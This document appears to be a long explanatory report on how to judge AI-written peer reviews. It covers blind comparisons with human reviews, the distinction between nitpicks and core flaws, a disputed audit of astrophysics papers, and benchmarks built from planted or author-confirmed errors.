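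*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes the seven topics as rapidPeer's own evaluation areas. The complaint about criteria may still be less serious than it sounds, because the AI also won the overall comparisons, which did not depend on the topics.

The point applies more strongly to the editors, because they had not read the manuscripts. Suppose an editor receives the review of the invented paper, with its four correct criticisms and four based on misreadings. Without reading the paper, the editor can't tell which are which. The editor can judge whether the review is clear, thorough and constructive, but a confident misreading may look as good as a correct criticism. Li made a similar complaint about how closely the editors had read.

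GPT-5.5 had the same disadvantage at first, because it made its overall rankings from the reviews alone. King and Worthington anticipated this and several other problems:

- They gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscripts in a later check. As Dolan reports, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.
- AI models can prefer text written by other AI models, so King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews kept their advantage.
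- They also kept it when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length, so padding does not explain the result.
- In an audit of the reviews written without web search, 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims found an error (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%).

These checks make it unlikely that style or length decided the comparison. Despite the objections, Erz credits King and Worthington with a wide range of checks and a frank discussion of the study's limits. King and Worthington also disclosed that they had created and run rapidPeer, whose human reviews did worse in the comparison.

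The audit seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose experts found more errors in the AI reviews than in those of the best referees. This may be partly because Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models the experts assessed and the two studies covered different fields. The studies also defined errors differently. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so unverifiable claims did not count as errors. Kim and colleagues' experts rejected a criticism if they had any doubt about it. A criticism such as "this effect is probably too small to matter in practice" could pass the audit because the manuscript doesn't contradict it, but an expert who knows the field could still reject it.

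The audit also doesn't measure recall. A review can be free of factual errors and still miss the paper's worst problem. GPT-5.5 would detect the omission only if the human review mentioned the problem or GPT-5.5 found it in the manuscript.

### The cardiology study

Editors also preferred AI reviews in an earlier, smaller study. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to review 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, half of them accepted and half rejected. Two investigators rewrote all 118 human and AI reviews to fit one template, removing signs of AI writing such as nested lists and stock openings. Two editors then scored each review on seven qualities without knowing its source.

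The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The biggest gaps were in precision (how specific and accurate the criticism was) and balance. The AI recommendations matched the journal's decisions about as often as the human reviewers' majority recommendation did (67.5% vs. 71.9%).

The common template hides a review's source better than anything in the author surveys, although Zancanaro and colleagues accept that the editors may still have recognised some AI reviews. The scores are harder to interpret, because the AI reviews scored so close to the maximum that the scale could hardly distinguish a good one from an excellent one, and the researchers did not measure how well the two editors agreed. The human reviews were also ordinary ones, whereas King and Worthington had chosen theirs for quality.

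Some recent comparisons favour AI, but King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which the human reviewers' points were more detailed and varied than ChatGPT's.

### What each judge can see

The table compares the four kinds of judge as researchers have used them so far. Some of the weaknesses could be fixed. For instance, an editor could read the paper, though that would take much longer.

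| Judge | Knowledge of the work | Stake in the outcome | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | What they did and still remember, including what the paper leaves out | High | Low, because they already know the paper | Prefer favourable reviews; reject sound criticisms they hadn't thought of |
| Outside experts | The paper, its files and the customs of the field | Usually low, but they may be rivals or friends of the authors | Several hours per paper | Disagree about significance; can't see what the authors left out |
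| Editors | Long experience of reviews, but sometimes not the paper itself | Low | Low if they read only the reviews | Mistake a confident, well-written criticism for a correct one |
| AI models | Whatever files they receive, plus general knowledge | None, but they may favour AI-written text | Probably a few dollars per paper at most | Approve too many criticisms; share the AI reviewer's blind spots |

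Experts, editors and AI models can all work from the same files, so adding more of them makes a grade less noisy but doesn't reveal a failed run missing from those files. But they can be much more useful than an author when a criticism concerns a mistake the author doesn't understand, as with the curved relationship in the German surnames study.

### When to trust the author over the expert

An author's judgment should outrank an outside expert's on what the researchers did. Suppose an AI reviewer writes that a machine learning team seems to have tuned its own method more carefully than the rival method it compares it with. The paper doesn't describe the tuning, so an outside expert can only call the criticism plausible, and a strict one might mark it incorrect for lack of proof. The team knows that it tried 200 settings for its own method and five for the other. If it admits this, the grader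 should count the criticism as correct, whatever the expert thought.

A denial of a criticism deserves less trust, because the authors benefit from it. If they say they tuned both methods equally, the grader should ask for the experiment logs. If they can't produce any, they may still be right, but the grader should record the criticism as unresolved.

Questions about what a paper says don't require an author's judgment. The air pollution dispute was about whether the paper described a correction, and anyone who found the passage could settle it. An author may find the passage fastest, and an AI judge with the full text can check the quotation.

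Outside experts should judge how much a weakness matters to the field. Authors who have defended a choice for months are poorly placed to judge how serious a problem it is, even when they describe it honestly. Stefan Schmukle, for example, had all the facts about his finger-length study in 2007 and still did not see the problem.

Experts also know which demands are reasonable in their field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant. The researchers kept such material inside CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and nobody expected them to publish it. The paper's authors would probably have given the same answer, but the expert's is more convincing because the authors had an obvious reason to dismiss the criticism. However,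 a custom can be normal in a field and still be bad for science.

One expert is not enough, however, since two experts disagreed about significance 40% of the time. A grader could first ask the authors for the facts, then give them to at least two experts, who would rate the criticism's significance independently. The experts should not learn whether the authors thought the problem was serious. In the tuning example, they would learn that the authors tried 200 settings for one method and five for the other, and would decide whether the paper's main comparison could still be trusted.

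## Nitpicking: criticisms that are correct but unimportant

Two experts who agree that a criticism is true often disagree about whether it matters. People make this worse by using "nitpick" both for trivial errors, such as a misplaced comma, and for fair points they would rather not deal with.

### What counts as a nitpick

A nitpick is a criticism that is correct but makes no difference to the paper's main claims or usefulness. A core flaw is a weakness that, if real, undermines a main claim, meaning that readers who accepted it would have to drop the claim, narrow it or believe it much less.

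Many criticisms are neither nitpicks nor challenges to a paper's conclusions. For example, if authors leave out a setting that others need to repeat an experiment, their conclusions may be sound, but the paper is less useful. The table shows how the categories apply to an imaginary paper whose authors say that their training method beats a rival on ten tasks.

| Criticism | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
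| The team tried 200 settings for its own method and five for the rival | Core flaw | The tuning could explain the whole advantage |
| The paper doesn't give the learning rate | Useful, but not a core flaw | Other people can't repeat the experiment |
| One score is 81.3 in the text and 81.4 in the table | Nitpick | Nobody would use the paper differently |
| The mismatch between 81.3 and 81.4 makes the results untrustworthy | Inflated | The mismatch is real but trivial |
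| The team tested only nine tasks | False | The tenth is in the appendix |
| The team should test more tasks | Generic | It applies to almost any paper in the field |

An inflated criticism is true of the paper but overstates how much the problem matters. A grader who records only "correct" or "incorrect" can't capture both the truth and the exaggeration, so truth and severity need separate marks. Generic criticisms can be true, and occasionally important, but a reviewer could write them without reading the paper.

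The size of a discrepancy is a poor guide to its importance. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an audit that an American company carried out with AI agents on papers presented as talks at the ICML 2026 conference. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released had trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. A reviewer who spotted the wrong percentage would have found a core flaw.

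One way to judge an error's severity is by its consequences. Every error in Son and colleagues' test had led to a correction or retraction. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, similarly looked for critical errors in papers that authors had withdrawn. This approach is simple, but a correction can leave a paper's main claim intact.

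Another approach is to ask which claim a criticism disputes. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) did this for 60 reviews of rejected NeurIPS submissions. It found 168 weaknesses that seemed to challenge something the authors had asserted, and could link 120 of them to a specific claim. Requiring reviewers to name the disputed claim would expose many nitpicks, since a paper's main claims rarely depend on whether a number is 81.3 or 81.4.

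It would not settle whether the objection is sound. In a small pilot, five researchers rated how well-founded each weakness was, and their agreement was below 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ou and colleagues also set aside complaints about key omissions, though such omissions can be core flaws too.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a new method scores 74.0 and a competing method scores 72.5, with one run of each, and a reviewer complains that the table has no error bars. This is one of the most common criticisms in machine learning. Whether it is a nitpick depends on how much the scores vary between runs.

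If individual runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3, and a gap of 1.5 is far too large to be luck. If individual runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Two equally good methods would then differ by at least 1.5 points about 60% of the time, so the experiment would not show that either method is better, and readers could not see this without error bars.

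The reviewer's sentence is the same in both cases, and neither an outside expert nor an AI judge can tell from the paper alone whether it is a nitpick. Until someone reports how much the results vary between runs, a grader should record the severity as unknown. A reviewer can still improve on "no error bars" by writing that a 1.5-point gap from single runs may be noise, which explains why the omission could matter.

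The other hard case is a limitation that the authors already admit. Suppose they tested a music model only on Western music and disclose this near the end of the paper. If the abstract also restricts the conclusion to Western music, a reviewer who repeats the limitation adds nothing. But if the abstract says that the model understands music in general, the main claim is still too broad, and disclosing the limitation later doesn't fix that. The grader should therefore compare the admitted limitation with the claim in the title and abstract. This would also help with complaints like the one from the computer vision author in Leblanc and Picek's trial, who objected that an AI review had amplified limitations the paper acknowledged.

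### How often reviews contain each kind

False criticisms are easier to count than nitpicks. For *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students in AI judged 514 weaknesses and 143 questions from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses were based on something incorrect and that the reviewed papers already answered 26.4% of the questions.

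These were official conference reviews, most of them written before ChatGPT existed, so the figures are a baseline for human reviewers. The students chose papers close to their own interests, and their agreement with each other was only moderate. Still, 15.2% falls between the error rates that Kim and colleagues' experts found for the best and worst human referees of papers in *Nature* journals.

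Ryu and colleagues also found that a criticism is easier to judge in parts. Many weaknesses contain several premises, some of them unstated, and a reviewer may be right about one and wrong about another. When the researchers scored each premise separately, the F1 between GPT-5 and the students rose from 0.22 to 0.48, which is still too low for GPT-5 to replace the students. The scores also measure only whether a criticism is correct, so any of the 85% of weaknesses that passed could be nitpicks.

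Automated searches for errors give a rough idea of how many correct criticisms are minor. Bianchi and colleagues built their GPT-5 checker to ignore novelty, clarity, grammar and typos, yet only about a third of the objections they confirmed could affect a result or mislead a reader. The news report by 程 gives per-paper figures that appear to come from the same study. The checker flagged something in 99.2% of papers, the figure used in the headline, but flagged a substantive error in only 30.8% of NeurIPS papers and 23.8% of ICLR papers.

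Mathematics shows a similar pattern. A chart in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, sorts preprints by the worst problem that a search for counterexamples turned up. The percentages for 656 papers from before August 2026 correspond to the following counts:

| Result | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 | 35.7% |
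| Edge: the meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 183 | 27.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 | 30.5% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 | 5.9% |

For every paper with a major error, about ten had only a minor or edge-case error. Some of these lesser errors are more than nitpicks, because another mathematician could rely on a false statement even if its authors could easily fix it. But a reviewer that reported every error with equal emphasis would make the 39 major errors hard to find.

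*ReviewBench* compares the importance of comments in human and AI reviews, using 145,021 comments on papers from ICLR, *Nature Human Behaviour* and the life sciences journal *eLife*. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and R3, a commercial system that combines several AI agents. The researchers called a comment consequential if it could undermine one of a paper's major claims. R3 made such comments more often than the other reviewers.

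The result changed when the researchers looked only at critical comments and compared reviewers paper by paper. Human reviewers had the highest consequential rate on more papers than any AI reviewer did, despite a lower average. This was possible because human rates clustered near 0% and 100%. For example, if a human reviewer scores 100% on three papers and 0% on two, while an AI reviewer scores 70% on all five, the human has the higher rate on three papers but averages only 60%.

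Short reviews could explain some of this clustering, because a reviewer with only one critical comment can only score 0% or 100%. Comments are also rated by how they would affect the paper if they were true, so a confident misreading that calls a proof invalid would count as consequential. The comparison therefore shows that AI reviewers aim at major claims at least as often as people do on average, but not that they find more core flaws.

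### The 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced on X that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in heavily cited papers. The audit's website listed 872 of them in astrophysics. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, responded on 19 November with *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), which disputes both the scale of the audit and the errors themselves.

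Handmer announced that about 150,000 papers had been indexed and 50,000 audited. According to Durrett, the 50,000 got only a shallow screening for signs such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and it found very little. Claude examined only 659 papers in detail, starting with the 200 most cited, and all 872 errors came from those 659.

That is 1.3 major errors per paper. In Gehrunger's chart, about one mathematics paper in 17 had a major error, and Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a substantive error in less than a third of AI papers. The fields and methods differ, but a rate this high suggests that the audit used a low threshold for "major".

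Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the errors in papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues, who simulated how galaxies of different masses build up heavy elements and reported that their simulations matched observations. Astronomers estimate the amount of heavy elements from a galaxy's light with conversion formulas called calibrations, and different calibrations can give different answers for the same galaxy. Claude objected that the match depended on mixing calibrations for galaxies at different distances.

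Torrey thought that "match" was perhaps generous but not an error, because the authors had evidence for it. The audit's proposed correction also relied heavily on one calibration, something astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the original claim, having co-written one of the papers that the audit listed as critical of it.

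By the definitions above, this criticism is inflated. Claude noticed a real choice in the analysis, and a referee might reasonably have asked for more cautious wording. Durrett's reply implies that the website rated the problem moderate, even though the headline counted it among the major errors.

Another entry concerned a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on how to simulate exploding stars. Claude objected that one step in the method breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the authors claim. Even if Claude is right, the error could be as small as a trillionth or as large as a tenth. To tell whether the objection is a nitpick or a core flaw, somebody would have to measure the error and check whether it changes the simulated galaxies.

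Torrey's check is not enough to estimate how many of the 872 errors are real, because Torrey looked at only a few and chose familiar papers. Handmer does not appear to have publicly answered the case-by-case objections. Checking a random sample would be more informative than arguing further about individual entries. If specialists checked 50 randomly chosen entries and rejected half, the true share of bad ones would probably lie between 36% and 64%.

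In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) took a more cautious approach, using AI to check a few dozen published papers and personally verifying each mistake it flagged before reporting the results. There were only five mistakes, and all were real.

### Finding more problems and raising more trivial ones

A reviewer who mentions every suspicion will find more core flaws but also raise more false and trivial points. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) studied this trade-off with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. People inserted bugs into the code, so the researchers knew what CriticGPT should find. Critiques that listed more problems caught more of these bugs but also contained more nitpicks and imaginary bugs.

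The researchers made the balance adjustable. CriticGPT wrote many versions of each critique, another model scored each version for quality, and the researchers added a bonus for every problem listed:

$$\text{total} = \text{quality} + \lambda \times \text{number of problems}$$

Suppose one version lists three problems and has a quality score of 2.0, while another lists eight and scores 1.2. Each listed problem adds λ to the score. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.0, so the shorter version ranks first. If λ is 0.3, they are 2.9 and 3.6, so the longer one does. The best λ depends on the purpose. A programmer checking medical software, for example, might accept dozens of false alarms to catch one more bug. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

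Newer results suggest that the trade-off persists in reviews of research papers. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 found more of the criticisms that human reviewers considered important when it could make fifteen criticisms instead of five. If it used the whole allowance both times, the first five added an average of about 5.3 percentage points of recall each, and the next ten about 1.6 each. The longer list therefore found fewer important human criticisms per item. This doesn't show that the later items were nitpicks, because some may have been valid points that no human had made.

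Better accuracy only partly solves the problem, because a model that never misreads a paper can still produce a long list of true but trivial complaints. Training can discourage these complaints more directly, as *PaperCritic* does by giving minor criticisms no credit toward precision.

But discouraging nitpicks can also suppress criticisms of core flaws, because the two may look the same. An AI reviewer told to leave out minor points might fail to mention missing error bars, which could be the paper's most serious problem. Ranking the criticisms is safer than deleting them. The reviewer can put the few that threaten a main claim at the top and keep the rest in a separate list, which authors can skim and area chairs can ignore.

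### Why AAAI's respondents and outside experts disagreed

AAAI's respondents thought that AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more than human reviews did. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that outside experts rated the correct criticisms of all three AI reviewers as more significant, on average, than those of the best human referees.

The instructions are probably the biggest reason. Kim and colleagues allowed only five criticisms and excluded minor ones, which removed most of the opportunity to nitpick. AAAI's system examined every paper in five stages, and authors complained that its reviews were too long.

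The studies also measured different things. Suppose an AI review makes 20 correct criticisms, 12 important and 8 minor, while a human review makes 5, 2 of them important and 3 minor. The AI's criticisms are more significant on average, since 60% of them are important compared with 40% of the human's. But a reader of the AI review has to get through 8 minor points instead of 3, and may well call it more nitpicking.

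AAAI also asked about *emphasis*, which an average of significance ratings doesn't capture. A review that gives a paragraph to a typo and one line to a broken proof emphasizes the wrong one, even if both points are correct. The experts rated each criticism separately, so they had less reason to notice whether a review put its main point first.

The judges, models and fields also differed. Authors have a reason to dismiss serious criticisms as minor, but their defensiveness can't be the main explanation, because committee members, who had no need to defend the paper, supplied most of the ratings of AI reviews at AAAI.

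Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having the same model review the same papers with and without a limit of five criticisms, and having the same people judge each criticism and each review as a whole. If the complaints about nitpicking disappeared under the limit, the instructions would be causing the nitpicking rather than the model's judgment.

### What authors know about severity

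Authors can often say whether fixing a problem would change the result, because they have the data or know how the argument works. In the error-bar example, they may have run the experiment ten times but reported only one run.

A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a paper that gave a counterexample to a lemma in one of the mathematician's papers. The lemma was false, but the theorem in that section did not need it. The critic, whom the mathematician suspected of using AI, had missed a worse problem earlier in the mathematician's paper, which misdescribed a key definition on which all the later results depended. The mathematician thought this second error was fixable, though fiddly.

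Authors have a motive to say that an error doesn't affect their theorem. Here the claim is more believable because the author volunteered a more serious error at the same time, but graders will rarely have that kind of evidence.

Castillo-Ramirez had also privately wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in the last section of a 2023 paper was entirely correct. When asked to check the paper, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported a mistake in the proof of a theorem in that section, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed it. Castillo-Ramirez could have put that calculation on a sealed list beforehand, with a note of which results would fail if it was wrong.

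In a small test, *ReviewScore* had Claude Sonnet 4 judge review points with and without the authors' replies. The replies raised its F1 against the graduate students' judgments from 0.40 to 0.49 for criticisms that came with reasons, but lowered it from 0.22 to 0.13 for bare assertions. The researchers argue that authors' replies provide useful evidence about specific arguments but otherwise pass on the authors' bias.

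This is only suggestive, because there were 92 bare assertions and the replies helped with those as well on another measure of agreement. The students could also read the authors' replies, so some of the improvement may have come from the model and the students relying on the same source.

A grader can use what authors know about severity without simply trusting them. Authors who write a sealed list of weaknesses should rate how serious each one is as they write it, so that they can't downgrade it after a reviewer finds it. If they call a criticism that isn't on the list a nitpick, the grader should ask which results depend on the disputed step and how correcting it changes them. The grader should give much more weight to "We reran it and the gap is still 1.4 points", which an outsider can check against the logs, than to "This does not affect our conclusions", especially if the authors haven't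 tried the fix.

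## Core flaws that AI reviewers miss

Anyone with the paper can check whether a review's criticisms are false. But an author who rates a review sees only what it contains, so even thousands of ratings can't show how many core flaws the reviewer missed.

Overall recall can also hide these misses. The invented paper's two AI reviewers each find four of its ten weaknesses, a recall of 40%. If J is the paper's one core flaw, only the second reviewer has caught it.

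Core flaws are also rare. In Gehrunger's chart, about one mathematics paper in 17 had a major error. To estimate a reviewer's recall to within ten percentage points, a researcher needs around 100 core flaws, which at that rate means finding every core flaw in some 1,700 papers. Researchers have therefore started from known flaws that they planted themselves, that authors admitted, or that human reviewers raised.

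### Planted errors in accepted papers

Biswas and colleagues tested AAAI's review system on a set of planted errors called SPECS, after the five things the system examines: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. They took 120 papers that AAAI had accepted the year before and had GPT-5.4 plant the errors in the source files. For each error, the model identified a passage, wrote a replacement and explained why a reviewer ought to catch it. A program accepted the edit only if the original passage was at the location the model gave and the edited file still produced a readable paper.

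This produced 783 copies of papers, each with one planted error. The AAAI system, running on GPT-5, reviewed every copy, and the researchers compared it with a single prompt. Another model judged whether each review had identified the planted error. Two people checked a sample of the errors to see whether they were worth raising in a review.

| Type of error | Errors | Found by single prompt | Found by AAAI system | Both checkers thought worth raising |
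|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

"Significance" here refers to how a paper's contribution compares with earlier work, not to how severe an error is. The AAAI system did worst on these errors, but the last column suggests that many of them were poor test cases. If three sevenths of the 154 were worth raising, that makes 66, and the system found 69 errors of this type. With only seven errors checked, we can't tell whether it found every important one or hardly any.

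The system also found at least 13 errors that it then left out of the final review. Its significance stage identified 82 of the 154 errors, but the review mentioned only 69.

### Errors that break a main claim

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) focused on core flaws, whereas a SPECS error doesn't have to threaten a paper's conclusions. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list the main claims of 623 ICML 2025 papers and then insert an error to invalidate each claim. Each error had to be a conceptual mistake that fitted its surroundings and that a reader could detect from the text alone.

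The researchers then removed the easy errors. The model that had planted the errors discarded those it rated too obvious and searched for the rest, and the researchers dropped any it found. Only 632 of GPT-5's 9,154 errors remained. The finished test has 713 errors from the two models, with each error in its own copy of a paper.

Five models searched these papers for the planted errors, and each could submit up to ten passages, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, listing the error 39.1% of the time, but it ranked the error first only 9.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the error 19.8% of the time.

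The filtering makes these scores much lower. In the final filter, Xi and colleagues removed 726 of 1,358 errors (53%) based on GPT-5's search. The 39.1% is therefore good for comparing models but gives little indication of what share of core flaws GPT-5 would miss in ordinary papers.

In a second search, GPT-5 found 30.9% of the errors that it had planted and then missed during filtering. This search used PDFs and more lenient grading, which may explain some of the difference. But chance probably matters too, and a second run of the same reviewer may catch a flaw that the first run missed.

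### Results for current models

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, published in November. They planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, all posted after the models' training data ended. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a mismatch between methods and results. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions.

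The table shows the share of errors that three models found, first with a one-sentence request for a referee report and then with 978 lines of instructions.

| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
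| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Given the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found more than five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A miss rate for "AI reviewers" therefore means little without the name of the model and the prompt it was given.

Instructions can also determine whether a reviewer uses its tools. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets the model run calculations and download papers. Given the short request, it ran no scripts and found 28.8% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 scripts in total and found 61.0%. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, saw a similar effect in two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B. They found 12.1% of 145 planted errors when reviewing normally and 22.2% after a one-sentence instruction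 to verify the paper.

Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Skepthical, a reviewer they had built that reads the cited papers and checks equations with algebra software. It found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5, with a shorter version of the instructions, found 68.9% and 76.1%.

Two other tests from 2026 gave similar results. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of planted errors by itself and 11.8 percentage points more when run inside a review system called OpenAIReview. In Litvak's psychology papers, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 of 100 errors in March. The newer Claude Opus 4.8, with extended thinking, caught 52 in June, possibly because it raised fewer points in total (227 compared with 310).

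These results do not measure how often reviewers find core flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues' subtle errors include typos, and even a blatant error, such as percentages that add up to more than 100, may not affect a main claim. The stronger reviewers found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, which is mildly encouraging.

Human reviewers may not do better. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. This is only one experiment, and the result may not hold for other flaws.

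### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Planting an error in a paper changes the text but not the research behind it. Suppose an editor changes a sentence so that the authors seem to have tuned their method on the test data, which would inflate its scores. The tables still contain scores from a sound experiment, and another section may still describe the correct procedure, so a reviewer can catch the planted error by noticing the contradiction.

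If the authors had really made this mistake, the whole paper would be consistent with it, so the flaw would be harder to find by comparing passages, although suspiciously high scores might reveal it. Authors who half suspect a problem may also word nearby claims carefully, and there is no reason to expect this from an editing model.

Planted errors can also make a reviewer look worse than it is. Accepted papers have mistakes of their own, so a reviewer with ten slots may fill several with those and get no credit. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to limit this problem, but couldn't eliminate it.

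Another problem is that the unedited paper is usually online. A model may have seen it in training or find it with a web search, and then notice the changed passage. The AAAI system could search the web only in its significance stage, and it did worst on significance errors, so finding original papers online probably hadn't helped it much.

Planted errors are best for comparing how well reviewers catch a particular kind of error. Overall recall depends heavily on the mix of errors planted, and Zubeldia and colleagues accept that their mix may not match the one in real papers. Based on the SPECS results, the AAAI system's recall would be 76% on a set of only correctness errors and 45% on a set of only significance errors.

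### Errors that authors later confirmed

Son and colleagues built the SPOT test from errors that authors had acknowledged, which avoids the artificiality of planted errors. But each error had to pass several filters. The researchers began with withdrawn papers and PubPeer comments, and GPT-4o kept about 27,000 that pointed to a specific place in a paper. It then removed errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. After the researchers also excluded papers from before 2024, 273 remained. They kept only those that the authors had acknowledged and that passed a check by hand, which left 83 papers.

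The sample of 91 errors is oddly skewed. In it, 37 errors are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated images and 18 are mismatched data. Only two concern the set-up of an experiment, such as a missing control. The researchers had limited the number of duplicated images, which would otherwise have far outnumbered the other errors.

A reviewer's score depends heavily on this mix. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors within four attempts but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, which is weaker at mathematics, found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

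Jayaram and colleagues compare their 2026 results, including the Paper Assistant Tool's 89.7%, with o3's 21.1%, but they tested only mathematical errors, while o3's score covers every type. Of the 48 errors that don't depend on figures, o3 found 34.6%, so the gain since 2025 is still large but smaller than the comparison suggests. The newer test also had only 29 errors, so the Paper Assistant Tool's result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 96%.

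WithdrarXiv, a much larger source, contains about 14,000 papers that authors withdrew from the preprint server arXiv, along with the reasons they gave. About 6,000 of the withdrawals were for critical errors. Many authors said only that their paper contained a mistake, so Zhang and Abernethy kept 1,225 papers whose authors identified a detectable error and tested models on 245 of them.

With up to five guesses per paper, o3 identified the authors' error in 48.2% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified it in 11.0%, largely because it reported no problem in 65% of the papers. All these models date from the first half of 2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

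The grading was a large source of uncertainty. A reviewer's guess counted as correct only if two models both judged that it matched the authors' note. o3's score would have been 80.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge and 50.2% with o3 as the only judge. In one case, the authors had blamed equation 13 and the reviewer had criticised an unnumbered equation. Gemini accepted the match on the grounds that the two were "extremely likely" to be the same.

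### Selection and leaked answers

Both tests include only errors that somebody noticed and the authors then conceded. Researchers can defend a badly controlled experiment for years but can seldom argue with a mathematical counterexample, which may be one reason why about four fifths of Zhang and Abernethy's test papers are in mathematics and physics. Neither test includes flaws that nobody has caught, which are the ones people most need a good reviewer to find.

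Some models may also have seen the answers in training, because all the papers Zhang and Abernethy used were withdrawn by September 2024 and later models could have been trained on the withdrawal notes. Zhang and Abernethy turned off web search and argue that models rarely memorise individual documents. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, offers some support for that argument. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, three open models wrongly classed 82% to 88% of them as not retracted.

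That is only partly reassuring. The most capable commercial models may have memorized more, and a model could benefit from having seen a corrected proof even if it can't identify the original as retracted. Son and colleagues guarded against leaks by using recent papers, but this protection weakens with time, since models released in 2026 may have trained on the corrections or on SPOT itself, which is public. A grader could check for leaks by comparing a model's recall on errors confirmed before its training cutoff with its recall on errors confirmed later.

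*Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that the SPOT and WithdrarXiv tests used prompts written specifically to extract errors, so they measure a model's raw ability to find them. A model may find fewer errors when it also has to summarise the paper, list its strengths and comment on its novelty. Alharbi's results suggest that the difference can be large.

### Weaknesses that human reviewers raised

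Human reviews contain kinds of objections that the other two sources mostly lack, such as that a comparison is unfair or a claim goes beyond the evidence. In a study of 1,404 conference submissions, panels of eight models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues posted the study on 3 December 2026.

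Some of the criticisms the models missed may have been false. If 15.2% of the human criticisms were false, as in *ReviewScore*, and the models missed all of those, they would still have missed between 21% and 38% of the sound ones. Many of these could be minor points, since the figures don't separate core flaws from other criticisms.

The omissions may still affect decisions. Wei and colleagues had nine models decide whether to accept papers based on their reviews. The models unanimously contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. For one paper that the conference rejected, all nine models favored acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but most favored rejection after reading the human reviews.

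This doesn't prove that the AI reviews were worse. Conferences make poor decisions too, and the researchers compared the models with decisions that the human reviews had influenced. But it fits the view of about half of the AAAI committee members, who thought the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught.

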